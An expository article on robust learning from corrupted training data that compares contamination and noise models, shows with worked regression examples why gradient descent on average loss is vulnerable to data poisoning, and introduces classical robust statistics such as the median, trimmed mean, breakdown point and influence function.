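# Learning from corrupted training data: worst-case robust estimation and why plain gradient descent fails

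## The problem: fitting a model when some examples cannot be trusted

Learning from corrupted training data means fitting a model to a set of examples when an unknown part of the set is wrong. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s as robust statistics. In machine learning it also includes data poisoning, where someone plants or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) gives a range of causes, from a curator's errors and a poorly chosen statistical model to deliberate attacks. Because a deliberate attack need not look like random error, researchers usually study the worst case. They assume an adversary controls some share of the examples, specify exactly what the adversary may do, and ask how well any method can still learn.

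### Fitting by average loss

A training set is a list of n examples, z₁, …, zₙ. Often each example is a pair (x, y), where x holds the input features and y is the label that the model should predict. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, which we collect in a vector θ. A loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the example z, and training usually means looking for the θ that makes the average loss small:

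L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

The argument for minimizing the average loss depends on trusting that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution the model will later face. If they are, the average loss over a large sample is close to the expected loss on a new draw, so reducing the average to a small value also makes the expected loss small.

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of L, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the average loss rises fastest. Gradient descent starts from some θ₀ and repeatedly steps the other way:

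θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ) = θₜ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θₜ, zᵢ)

Here η is the step size. The right-hand form shows that every step is an average of n vectors, one from each example, so anyone who controls some of the examples also controls some of those vectors. This is why much of the theory concerns estimating a mean, which Kamath describes as a primitive underlying both gradient descent and linear regression.

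For example, suppose we count the links in ten emails. Five are legitimate, with 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 links, and five are spam, with 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. We first ignore the labels and fit a single number θ to the link counts, with loss ½(θ − x)². The gradient for one email is θ − x, and the ten counts average 4, so the gradient of the average loss is θ − 4. Starting from θ = 0 with step size η = 0.5, gradient descent moves to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and converges to 4, because the mean minimizes the average squared loss.

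### Mean, variance in a direction, covariance

For a random vector X with d coordinates, the mean μ = E[X] is the vector of the coordinates' expected values. The sample mean estimates μ by averaging the n examples. We measure the error of an estimate μ̂ by its straight-line distance from the true mean, ‖μ̂ − μ‖.

Variance needs more care in many dimensions, because a cloud of points can be narrow one way and wide another. Pick a direction, meaning a vector v of length 1, and project every point onto it. Each point becomes a single number, v·X, and the variance of that number is the variance in direction v:

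Var(v·X) = E[(v·(X − μ))²] = vᵀΣv, where Σ = E[(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ]

The d × d matrix Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. Together, these entries determine the variance in every direction. The largest eigenvalue of Σ is the greatest variance in any direction, and the corresponding eigenvector gives that direction.

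The four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (2, 2) and (−2, −2) all lie on one diagonal line. Their variance is 5 along that line and 0 across it. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 2.5, which could also be true of a round cloud, so looking at the coordinates one at a time would not reveal the line.

Two assumptions about clean data are common. One is that the data are Gaussian with identity covariance, N(μ, I), so the variance is exactly 1 in every direction. The other, much weaker, is only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. Kamath notes that under either assumption, when none of the data are corrupted, the sample mean is within a constant times √(d/n) of μ with probability at least 95%, and no estimator has a better rate.

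### What the adversary may do

Let P be the clean distribution we want to learn about, and let ε be the fraction of examples that are corrupted. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses **strong contamination**, the harshest of the usual models, as its standard. The algorithm specifies a sample size n, and n independent examples are drawn from P. An adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points. The algorithm then receives the n points without being told which ones were replaced. The paper requires ε to be below one half, because an adversary who controlled half the data could make the fake half as convincing as the real one.

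**Huber contamination** is an older, milder model of corruption. Each example comes independently from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be any distribution but the adversary must choose it before the sample is drawn. The adversary can add bad examples but cannot remove good ones.

**Contamination in total variation distance** is intermediate between them. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. The adversary chooses any distribution P′ within distance ε of P, and the algorithm receives n independent draws from P′. This adversary must commit before the data are drawn, as Huber's does, but unlike Huber's it can remove probability from one region of the clean distribution as well as add it to another.

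Researchers in learning theory developed similar models separately. Their basic setting is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which an unknown rule labels inputs from some distribution and the learner must, with high probability, return a rule that is rarely wrong. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, introduced the model now called **malicious noise**. Examples arrive one at a time, and each is independently selected for corruption with probability ε. The adversary can replace a selected example with any input and label, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, allowed this adversary unlimited computing power and access to the whole history of the learner's computation.

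*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) defines **nasty noise**, in which the adversary reads the full sample and chooses which examples to corrupt, instead of having coin tosses select them. In the usual definition, the number of corrupted examples follows a binomial distribution with n trials and mean εn. Otherwise, nasty noise is the same as strong contamination applied to labeled examples.

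Under **agnostic noise**, the adversary may change only the labels, on at most an ε share of the inputs. In the usual version, the adversary chooses the wrong labels in advance, as a function of the input. An adaptive version lets the adversary see the sample before choosing them.

Suppose ε = 0.2 in the example of the ten emails, and the adversary sends spam with 5 or 6 links and wants a filter that lets it through.

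| Model | What the adversary can do to the ten emails | A real situation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contamination | Swap the 5-link and 6-link spam for emails with 5 and 6 links marked legitimate. All ten now fit the rule "seven links or more is spam" | Someone with write access to the finished data set |
| Nasty noise | Make the same swap, except that the number of swaps varies by chance around two | The same |
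| Huber contamination | Fix a recipe in advance, say "6 links, legitimate", which fills each place with probability 0.2. Genuine 6-link spam still turns up and contradicts it | Web scraping, where a stranger can publish pages but cannot delete other people's |
| Total variation | Relabel 5-link and 6-link spam at the source, if it makes up at most a fifth of clean mail. The sample holds no contradictions | A source that differs slightly from the one the model will face |
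| Malicious noise | Wait for the coin. If it picks a 1-link legitimate email and a 7-link spam, overwrite those two, while the real 5-link and 6-link spam stays in place | User reports that arrive in a stream, where an abuser can read the earlier ones |
| Agnostic noise | Mark the 5-link and 6-link spam as legitimate, but leave every link count as it is | Careless labelling |

The last column is only a rough fit. If a scraper collects pages that an attacker already owns, the attacker has a chance to overwrite good text, which Huber's model does not cover. Careless labelling can also be much less harmful than the agnostic model assumes. If labellers flip labels purely at random, at any fixed rate below one half, many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy, a known result that Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) restate in *Is nasty noise actually harder than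 malicious noise?* But tired people mostly misjudge the hard cases, so their mistakes depend on the input, and it is safer to plan for a model in which the wrong labels may fall anywhere.

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies a special case of Huber contamination for regression, in which only the response (the label) is corrupted and the corruption may depend on the clean inputs. It also describes weaker models in which the corruption cannot depend on the inputs.

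### How the models compare

Any mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ lies within total variation distance ε of P, so the total variation adversary can do whatever Huber's can. The strong contamination adversary can in turn do whatever the total variation adversary can, up to chance variation in how many points change. A guarantee proved against strong contamination therefore also holds under the weaker models, which is the practical reason for preferring the strong model. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) uses a similar ordering, with an adaptive adversary that is the same as strong contamination and a weaker "stochastic" adversary that is similar to Huber's.

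*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares two contamination models for the task of deciding which of two fully specified distributions produced the data. It shows that total variation contamination at level ε, which also lets the adversary remove clean examples, requires at most a constant factor more samples than Huber contamination at level 2ε. The 2 in 2ε is the best possible constant in general. For this task, the power to remove clean examples therefore helps the adversary about as much as doubling the contamination level.

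Blanc and colleagues compared malicious and nasty noise for learners that must run in polynomial time. If the learner has to handle every input distribution, the two are essentially equivalent. An efficient learner for malicious noise yields an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same noise rate, with a modest loss in accuracy. This is because deleting clean examples amounts to changing the input distribution, which the learner can already handle. In other settings, the ability to delete clean examples can help the adversary far more.

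If the input distribution is fixed, that argument no longer applies and the equivalence fails. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which most cryptography rests), then for any factor r, however large, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate, but on which no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. The construction hides a secret key in the labels. To spoil one bit of the key, a malicious adversary has to add a false example beside the true one, so the learner sees a contradiction and knows to treat that bit as missing. A nasty adversary replaces the true example, and the learner cannot tell that the bit is wrong. In the example of the ten emails, too, malicious noise produced contradictions and nasty noise did not.

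The problem is artificial, and the gap disappears if running time is unlimited, because brute-force search reaches error proportional to ε in both models. The gap also shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate for a natural family of algorithms whose output does not change when someone adds the same input once with each label.

### Does it matter that the adversary sees the sample?

The models also differ in how much the adversary knows. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing the corruption, while an oblivious one chooses without seeing it. If seeing the sample makes the adversary more powerful, then keeping training data secret is a defence.

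Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, largely settle how the two kinds of adversary compare (this is Gregory Valiant, not the Valiant of the 1985 paper). They describe each kind of corruption by a cost for changing one example into another, with infinite cost for a forbidden change, and limit the average cost. The limit applies to changes in the actual sample for the adaptive adversary and to changes in the distribution for the oblivious one. Strong contamination and total variation contamination are the adaptive and oblivious forms of corruption under the same cost.

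Now take any algorithm A that uses n examples and works against the oblivious adversary. Collect a larger sample of m examples, let the adaptive adversary corrupt it, choose n of the m at random, and run A on those. The theorem is that this new procedure performs against the adaptive adversary just as A does against the oblivious one, up to a difference of γ in the probability of any outcome, provided that

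m = O(n⁴ (ln k)² / γ⁴)

where k is the largest number of different values that the adversary may give to any one example. Guy Blanc and three colleagues had defined this subsampling device earlier, in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), and the intuition is theirs too: the adversary cannot know which subsample the algorithm will use.

A small example from Blanc and Valiant shows why this intuition is not yet a proof. Let the clean data be fair coin flips, let A use n = 2 of them, and (for simplicity) let the adversary change up to half the sample. An adaptive adversary looks at all m flips and changes the minority to match the majority. The whole sample is then all heads or all tails, each with probability one half, and so is every subsample. An oblivious adversary using one fixed distribution cannot produce this, because two independent draws cannot always agree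 if heads and tails are equally likely. An oblivious adversary can produce it exactly by first tossing a private coin to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". This randomisation does not help the adversary, because at least one of the two fixed choices must do at least as well as their average.

The general proof always constructs such a randomised imitation. It fixes the values of p randomly chosen examples in the corrupted sample and treats each possible set of values as a separate case. Within a case, a random subsample of size n is close to independent, with an average error of at most √(n² ln k / 2p) + 2np/m. Fixing more values makes the subsample more independent but splits the adversary's strategy into more cases, and a single case can differ from anything an oblivious adversary is allowed to do. The error from this mismatch is roughly n√(p ln k / 2m). Reducing the first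 term of the earlier bound to about γ requires p near n² ln k / γ², and substituting that p into the mismatch error gives the stated m.

The domain size enters the bound through k. For deletions, or for changes to a two-valued label, k is 2 regardless of domain size. Under strong contamination an example may become anything, so k is the number of points in the domain. With d features stored at b bits each, ln k is about 0.7bd, which is large but manageable. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but it is of little use for deciding how much data to collect. With the hidden constant set to 1, n = 100, γ = 0.1 and label flips only, m is about 480 billion. With ten features of 32 bits and arbitrary replacement, it is a hundred thousand times more. Blanc and Valiant still suggest that practitioners try subsampling, since it is simple and does not require them to know which adversary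 they face.

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found the first such gap, in Gaussian mean testing. The task is to decide whether data come from N(0, I) or from N(μ, I) with μ at distance at least r from zero. Without corruption it takes about √d/r² samples, far fewer than the d/r² needed to estimate μ to within r. For small r, and ε somewhat smaller still, the number of samples required against an adaptive adversary is, up to logarithmic factors,

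max(√d/r², dε²/r⁴)

and against an oblivious one it is

max(√d/r², dε³/r⁴, min(d^(2/3) ε^(2/3)/r^(8/3), dε/r²))

When d is very large, the dominant terms are dε²/r⁴ against the adaptive adversary and dε³/r⁴ against the oblivious one, a ratio of 1/ε. If 1% of the data is corrupted, hiding the sample from the adversary therefore cuts the data requirement by a factor of about 100. In Blanc and Valiant's notation, some versions of the task can be solved with n samples against the oblivious adversary but need about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one. The gap remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add points, so it comes from the adversary seeing the data rather than from its ability to delete points.

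Blanc and Valiant add a simpler case, in which the task is to estimate the size of an unknown subset of M possible values from uniform draws from that subset. The number of repeated values indicates the size, and about √M draws are enough even if an oblivious adversary deletes a share of the distribution. An adaptive adversary can find the repeats in the sample and delete them. Among n draws there are on the order of n²/M repeated pairs, so an adversary who can delete εn draws can remove all the repeats until n is of order M. The task therefore needs about M draws against an adaptive adversary.

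On infinite domains, the gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries can become infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) describe a class of distributions that is learnable from clean samples, and also when an oblivious adversary adds points, but not when an adaptive adversary adds them. With the adaptive adversary, no amount of data guarantees an error within a constant multiple of the corrupted share. This adversary adds the points that a deleting adversary would have removed from a sample of some other distribution, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart. The result is consistent with the equivalence theorem, whose bound grows with ln k and so gives no guarantee when k is infinite. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived.

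Seeing the data helps an adversary less in the tasks closest to training a model. Canonne and colleagues point out that robust mean estimation needs the same order of samples, d/r² for error r, whether or not the adversary sees the data, and that the same appears to hold for covariance estimation and linear regression. For choosing between two known distributions, Vallinayagam and colleagues find that letting the adversary see the data has at most the effect of an arbitrarily small percentage increase in ε, plus a constant-factor increase in the samples needed. Keeping the data secret may be useful for other reasons, but it looks like a weak defence against poisoning when the task is estimation.

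### What a worst-case guarantee promises

A typical guarantee in this field has the following form. For every clean distribution P in a stated class, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean sample, the estimate satisfies

‖μ̂ − μ‖ ≤ err(ε, n, d)

for every corruption that the budget ε allows. Nothing in it describes the poisoned examples. They may be extreme or look perfectly ordinary, and they may be the work of someone who knows the algorithm line by line. The bound is also always about the clean distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane draw the contrast with agnostic learning, where the learner has to fit all the data it receives, bad labels included, as well as the best available rule can.

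The clean data must come from a stated class of distributions because no guarantee is possible without some assumption about it. Diakonikolas and Kane show this with distributions on the real line in which exactly one value x has positive probability, ε, and x is also the mean. With clean data, finding the mean is easy, since the first value to appear twice must be x. But an adversary with budget ε can change every copy of x to some other value, leaving no trace of the mean. Assumptions such as "Gaussian" or "variance at most 1 in every direction" rule this out by limiting how much a small share of clean examples can affect the mean. Even then, some error remains however large the sample grows.

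The other condition is the corruption budget ε. Kamath observes that for most estimation problems it makes little difference whether the algorithm knows ε. It can matter more in testing. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct a pair of distributions for which the optimal test for one corrupted share fails when the true share is only slightly larger. As the sample grows, the sum of that test's two error probabilities tends to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. People who scrape the web or collect user reports cannot observe ε directly, so the value used in the guarantee is a judgement about the source of the data and should be generous.

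## Why gradient descent on the average loss fails

Each step of gradient descent on the average loss follows the mean of the examples' gradients, and one extreme value can move a mean by any amount. In the ten-email example, if an adversary replaces the email that has 8 links with one that has 468, gradient descent converges to 50 links instead of 4, even though the other nine emails have seven or fewer.

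### One gradient can set the whole step

Write gᵢ for the gradient ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ) of example i at the current parameters, and suppose the adversary controls only the last example. To make the average of the n gradients equal some vector u, the adversary needs a poisoned example with gradient

gₙ = n·u − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)

Setting u = 0 stops training at the current parameters, and pointing u opposite to the average clean gradient moves the model in a direction that increases the clean loss. A larger training set only requires a longer gₙ, so the attack works at any dataset size if a single example can have a gradient of any length and direction.

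In linear regression it can. The model predicts the label as w·x, where the weights w are its parameters, and the usual loss is ½(w·x − y)². The gradient of that loss is

(w·x − y)x

which is the residual (the prediction minus the label) times the input. An extreme label makes the first factor large, and an extreme input makes the second factor large. Some robust losses cap the effect of the residual, but the input still multiplies whatever remains.

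Giving the examples unequal weights does not help, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved. They consider training spread over many machines, called workers, each of which computes a gradient and sends it to a central server. A "Byzantine" worker may send any vector at all, and whoever controls it knows what the others send. Suppose the server combines the reports V₁, …, Vₙ as λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with fixed weights λᵢ that are all non-zero. An adversary who controls only the last worker can report

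Vₙ = (1/λₙ)(u − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)

and the combination then equals u exactly. No fixed linear combination of this kind tolerates even one adversarial contributor. A weight of zero on the bad worker would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which worker that is. Clipping long gradients, or taking the geometric median of the gradients, avoids this proof because neither operation is linear, though both run into other trouble when the model has many parameters.

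A hostile worker has more freedom than someone who can only supply data, because the data supplier has to find an example that produces the wanted gradient. For convex losses, this restriction often makes little difference. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied personalised federated learning, where users train their own models and share a common one. They showed that, under conditions that standard linear and logistic regression can meet, a user who can steer the common model to a target by sending false gradients that converge can also bring it arbitrarily close to that target by supplying false data. The attacker may need a whole data set for this, although one example is enough in ordinary linear regression.

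### One example can choose the model

For any m clean examples and any target weights w, we can construct one poisoned example that makes w an exact minimizer of the average squared loss over all m + 1 examples.

First add up the clean gradients at the target and reverse the sign:

g = −Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Then let the poisoned example be

x = g, y = w·g − 1

At the target w, this example's residual is w·g − (w·g − 1) = 1, so its gradient is g. The clean gradients add up to −g, and the total is zero. Because the squared loss of a linear model is convex, w is a global minimum. If the clean inputs span the whole feature space, it is the only minimum, so any method that minimizes the average loss must return w.

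The construction comes from *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024). The printed proof cancels the mean of the clean gradients, but it needs to cancel their sum, because the poisoned example is a single term that has to balance m others.

A penalty on large weights does not prevent the attack, because the adversary can cancel the penalty's gradient at w along with the clean sum. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) also show that for least squares, with or without a penalty, any positive share of poisoned data can produce any target if inputs and labels are unrestricted. In robust statistics terms, least squares has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that an arbitrarily small corrupted share can drive the estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value.

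*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) gives a related result for a helpful teacher rather than an adversary. To give a learner an exact set of weights in linear regression with a squared penalty (ridge regression), the teacher needs only one example, or two if the model also has an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. An adversary must also counteract the clean examples already in the training data, but under squared loss this requires only a more extreme example.

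### A worked example

Suppose 99 clean examples have inputs x = 1 or x = −1 and labels y = 2x, so a line with slope 2 fits them exactly. The adversary adds one example and wants the fitted slope to be −5.

At slope −5, each clean example has gradient (−5x − 2x)x = −7x² = −7. The 99 gradients add up to −693, so g = 693 and the poisoned example is x = 693, y = −5 · 693 − 1 = −3466. We can check the result with the least-squares formula for a line through the origin:

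slope = Σxy / Σx² = (198 − 2,401,938) / (99 + 480,249) = −2,401,740 / 480,348 = −5

The natural defence of deleting the examples that the model fits worst removes clean data here and leaves the poisoned example in place. At slope −5, every clean example has a residual of size 7 and the poisoned example has a residual of 1, so the poisoned example has the lowest loss in the data set. Deleting the ten worst-fitting examples therefore removes ten clean ones. Refitting gives a slope of −5.0001, and another round of deletion removes more clean data. The poisoned example would stand out at the correct slope, where its residual is 4,852, but fitting by average loss never reaches that slope.

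A more immediate problem is that gradient descent can diverge on this data set. The curvature (second derivative) of the average loss is the average of x², which was 1 for the clean data and is now 480,348 / 100, or about 4,800. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reviews the standard result that gradient descent with step size η diverges on a quadratic loss if the curvature exceeds 2/η. A step size of 0.5 works well on the clean data, where each step halves the distance to the minimum. On the poisoned data, each step overshoots the minimum and lands about 2,400 times as far away on the other side. Starting from 0, the slope goes to about −12,000 and then to about 29 million.

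When a run diverges like this, the practitioner can at least see that something is wrong. But the usual response is to lower the step size, and with any step size below about 0.0004, gradient descent converges to −5. Divergence is also an unreliable warning in larger models, since *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that deep networks often exceed the quadratic limit without becoming unstable.

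The adversary can also choose a less conspicuous example. The gradient is the residual times the input, so making the input smaller and the residual larger by the same factor leaves the gradient unchanged. For any non-zero c, the example x = g/c, y = w·x − c has residual c and gradient g at the target. Adding any one of the examples in the table below to the 99 clean ones gives a slope of exactly −5.

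| Poisoned example | Size of its residual at slope −5 | Size of each clean residual | Curvature of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 693, y = −3466 | 1 | 7 | about 4,800 |
| x = 99, y = −502 | 7 | 7 | 99 |
| x = 1, y = −698 | 693 | 7 | 1 |

A check on the inputs catches the first example but misses the last, while a check on the loss does the opposite. The second example has exactly the same loss as the clean data. In this small data set, someone who plots all the points will spot any of the three. Data with thousands of features can't be plotted this way, so the defender has to decide in advance which quantities to check.

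### Logistic regression has a threshold

Hoang states the single-example result for logistic regression too, but it does not hold there. Logistic regression is the standard linear method for two-way classification. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). If we write t = y w·x, the product of w with the gradient of one example is

w·∇ℓ = −t / (1 + eᵗ)

This product can be arbitrarily large, but it never falls below about −0.278. For the attack to succeed, these products must add up to zero over the whole training set. If the clean examples contribute a positive total S, the adversary needs at least S/0.278 poisoned examples to cancel it. Lu and colleagues derive this threshold and show that reaching it is also sufficient when inputs are unrestricted, apart from some degenerate cases.

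If we keep the 99 clean inputs and label each one with its sign, each clean example contributes about 4.97 for a target weight of −5. The adversary then needs at least 1,766 poisoned examples, whereas one was enough against squared loss.

The threshold applies to a particular set of weights, not to the classifier's accuracy. In this example, any negative weight, however small, misclassifies all 99 clean points, and one poisoned example with x = 160 and label −1 is enough to bring the fitted weight to about −0.005. A single extreme input can therefore ruin the predictions even though a classification loss limits how far one example can push the weights.

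### When inputs have a limited range

Real data often have a natural range. A pixel has a value between 0 and 255, and a form can reject an age of 693. Hoang observes that limiting the inputs prevents one poisoned example from producing an arbitrary gradient. This is true in classification, where the labels are also limited. In regression, the label needs a limit too. In the last row of the table, the input x = 1 is ordinary, and the damage comes entirely from the label.

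An adversary with several examples can use less extreme labels. Suppose the 95 clean examples from before are joined by 5 poisoned ones, all with x = 1 and y = −38. The clean examples contribute 95 · 2 = 190 to Σxy and the poisoned ones contribute 5 · (−38) = −190, so the fitted slope is 0 and the model predicts zero for every input. Because every x is still 1 or −1, the curvature is still 1, and gradient descent converges smoothly with the step size that worked for the clean data. The poisoned examples have larger residuals than the clean ones, 38 against 2, so deleting the worst-fitting points would work here. Deletion failed in the first example, however, and someone who does not know which attack to expect cannot tell from the fit alone whether it will help or hurt.

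The same calculation gives a general condition. If the adversary controls a share ε of the data, then w can be a minimum only if

average poisoned gradient at w = −((1 − ε)/ε) · average clean gradient at w

The poisoned gradients must on average be 19 times as long as the average clean gradient at ε = 5%, and 99 times as long at ε = 1%. Any limit on gradient length therefore restricts which models the adversary can reach. If the labels in the example must lie between −2 and 2, the five poisoned examples do the most damage with y = −2 at x = 1, which lowers the slope from 2 to 1.8. For any ε, the slope is at least 2 − 4ε.

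So strict limits on both inputs and labels work well with one feature but help less with many. A vector whose d coordinates each lie between −1 and 1 can have length √d, and the adversary can point all the poisoned vectors in one direction while the clean ones point in many. Lu and colleagues found that a range limit only partly protected a model trained on real data. They trained logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and reached about 92% accuracy on clean data. They then added poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean set, keeping the original labels and adjusting the pixels until the poisoned gradients nearly cancelled the clean ones at a bad target model. Accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points, or by about 11 points when they restricted the poisoned images to the range of the clean data.

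### Smaller batches and more data

In practice most people train with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. One might hope that most batches would be clean. With ε = 1% and a batch of 256, the probability that a batch contains at least one poisoned example is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92

so about 92% of the steps include poisoned data. A batch of 32 contains a poisoned example only about 28% of the time. But then the poisoned example has a weight of 1/32 in the step and not 1/256, so it does more damage when it does turn up. The two effects cancel on average: over random batches, the expected step is the full average gradient, poisoned examples included. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, likewise take it as their starting point that ordinary mini-batch training cannot tolerate adversarial contributors.

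If we split the 100 examples in the worked example with x = 693 into ten batches of ten, nine batches are clean, and training on any one of them alone would give a slope of 2. The loss on the tenth batch has a curvature of about 48,000, so we need a very small step size to keep training stable. Suppose we choose the step size that moves the slope to the tenth batch's minimum, about −5.001, in one step. The next nine steps, on the clean batches, move the slope back towards 2 by a total of about 0.001, so the model stays at about −5 even though nine in ten steps use clean data.

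Collecting more data from the same source does not help either. If ε stays fixed as the sample grows, the average loss approaches

(1 − ε) · (expected loss on clean data) + ε · (expected loss on poisoned data)

and its minimum stays in the wrong place. With 9,500 clean examples and 500 poisoned ones at x = 1, y = −38, the slope is still exactly 0. More data reduces the random error of the estimate, which here means that the model settles on the wrong answer with greater precision. What does help is clean data from a source the adversary cannot reach, because that lowers ε. If there are still only 5 poisoned examples but 995 clean ones, the slope is 1.8.

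### The objective or the optimizer

So far, the failure could be due to either the objective (the average loss) or the optimizer (gradient descent). In linear regression we can tell which, because we can compute the minimum of the average loss without gradient descent. The least-squares formula gave −5 directly. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, also reaches −5, in a single step from any starting point. The failure is therefore due to the average loss, and a better optimizer would only reach the same wrong minimum faster.

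In the worked example, the average loss is about 24 at slope −5 and about 118,000 at the correct slope of 2, so an optimizer that returned 2 would have done badly at minimizing the average loss. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single adversarial example can substantially move the minimum of the average loss, and that corrupted gradients can control the path of gradient descent. Fixing only the path would leave the minimum where it is, but gradient descent can work well on a better objective.

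With neural networks, the optimizer affects how much harm an attack does. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports image-classification experiments in which the attacker could craft new poison at every step. With 1% poison, three of four runs of plain stochastic gradient descent diverged, while Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients, was only slowed down. Stopping training early also limited the damage.

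In the linear examples, the median of y/x still gives the right answer, 2. In the first example, 99 of the 100 values are 2 and one is about −5. In the example with five poisoned points, 95 are 2 and five are −38.

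## Estimating one number, and fitting a line, with classical robust statistics

The median gave the right slope in both examples because it depends on the order of the values and hardly at all on their size. When one of the ten link counts changes from 8 to 468, the mean moves from 4 to 50 but the median stays at 4, because both 8 and 468 are above the middle. In the 1960s statisticians developed a theory of methods that resist extreme values, first for estimating a single number and then for fitting lines.

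The theory began in 1960, when John Tukey asked what happens to a standard estimate if the true distribution differs slightly from the assumed one. Suppose we take n measurements with normal errors of variance 1. For large n, the mean has variance 1/n and the median about 1.57/n, so the mean is better. But if a tenth of the measurements come from an instrument whose errors have three times the standard deviation, both variances are about 1.80/n, and the mean is no longer better.

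In 1964 Peter Huber turned this question into a minimax problem. Under the contamination model now named after him, he looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance over the adversary's distribution Q. Hampel's *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992) credits Huber's paper with the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis developed two measures of an estimator's robustness, the breakdown point and the influence function.

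### Breakdown point

Let b(m) be the furthest that an adversary can move an estimate by replacing m of the n values. The breakdown point is the smallest share m/n for which b(m) is infinite. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023, lecture slides) instead uses the largest share for which b(m) is finite, which is lower by 1/n. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, which tends to zero as the sample grows.

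An adversary who changes the four smallest of the ten link counts (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8) to 468 raises the median to 7.5, which is a large error but still within the range of the clean data. Changing the 3 as well leaves 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and five copies of 468, which raises the median to 238. The median's breakdown point is therefore one half. Loh notes that no translation-invariant estimator can do better, meaning one for which adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate.

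The trimmed mean discards a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 10%, it drops one link count from each end, and the result is 4 whether the largest count is 8 or 468. If the adversary changes both a 7 and the 8 to 468, one 468 remains after trimming and the estimate rises to about 62. In large samples, the trimmed mean's breakdown point is β.

Deleting values more than three standard deviations from the mean can miss outliers, because outliers also inflate the standard deviation. The most extreme of n values can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. For ten values this limit is 3, so the rule never deletes anything. In larger samples, several outliers together can inflate the standard deviation enough that none is deleted. Loh warns that outliers may be hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to start from. The median absolute deviation,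 which is the median distance from the median, is a safer measure of spread. It is 3 for the corrupted link counts, so 468 is about 155 median absolute deviations from the median.

### Influence function

The breakdown point describes the worst that a large corruption can do. The influence function describes the effect of a very small one. Write T(F) for the value that an estimator approaches on a large sample from the distribution F, and mix in a tiny share t of copies of one value x:

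IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

Here Δₓ is the distribution that always returns x. If the adversary controls a small share ε of the data and puts all of it at x, the estimate moves by about ε · IF(x).

For the mean, the mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tx, so IF(x) = x − μ, which has no upper limit.

Let m be the median of a distribution with density f, and suppose x lies above m. The new median b satisfies (1 − t)F(b) = ½, so F(b) is about ½ + t/2, and b is about m + t/(2f(m)). The influence is therefore 1/(2f(m)) for any x above the median and −1/(2f(m)) for any x below it. For a standard normal, its magnitude is about 1.25, however extreme x is.

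For the trimmed mean of a standard normal, let q be the value that a share β of the distribution exceeds. The influence of a value x is x/(1 − 2β) between −q and q, and stays at ±q/(1 − 2β) further out. A value far outside the cut-offs is trimmed but still affects the estimate, because clean values near the cut-off that would otherwise have been trimmed stay in the average.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Largest influence, standard normal | Variance on clean normal data, times n |
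|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | unlimited | 1 |
| Median | ½ | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 10% | 1.60 | 1.06 |
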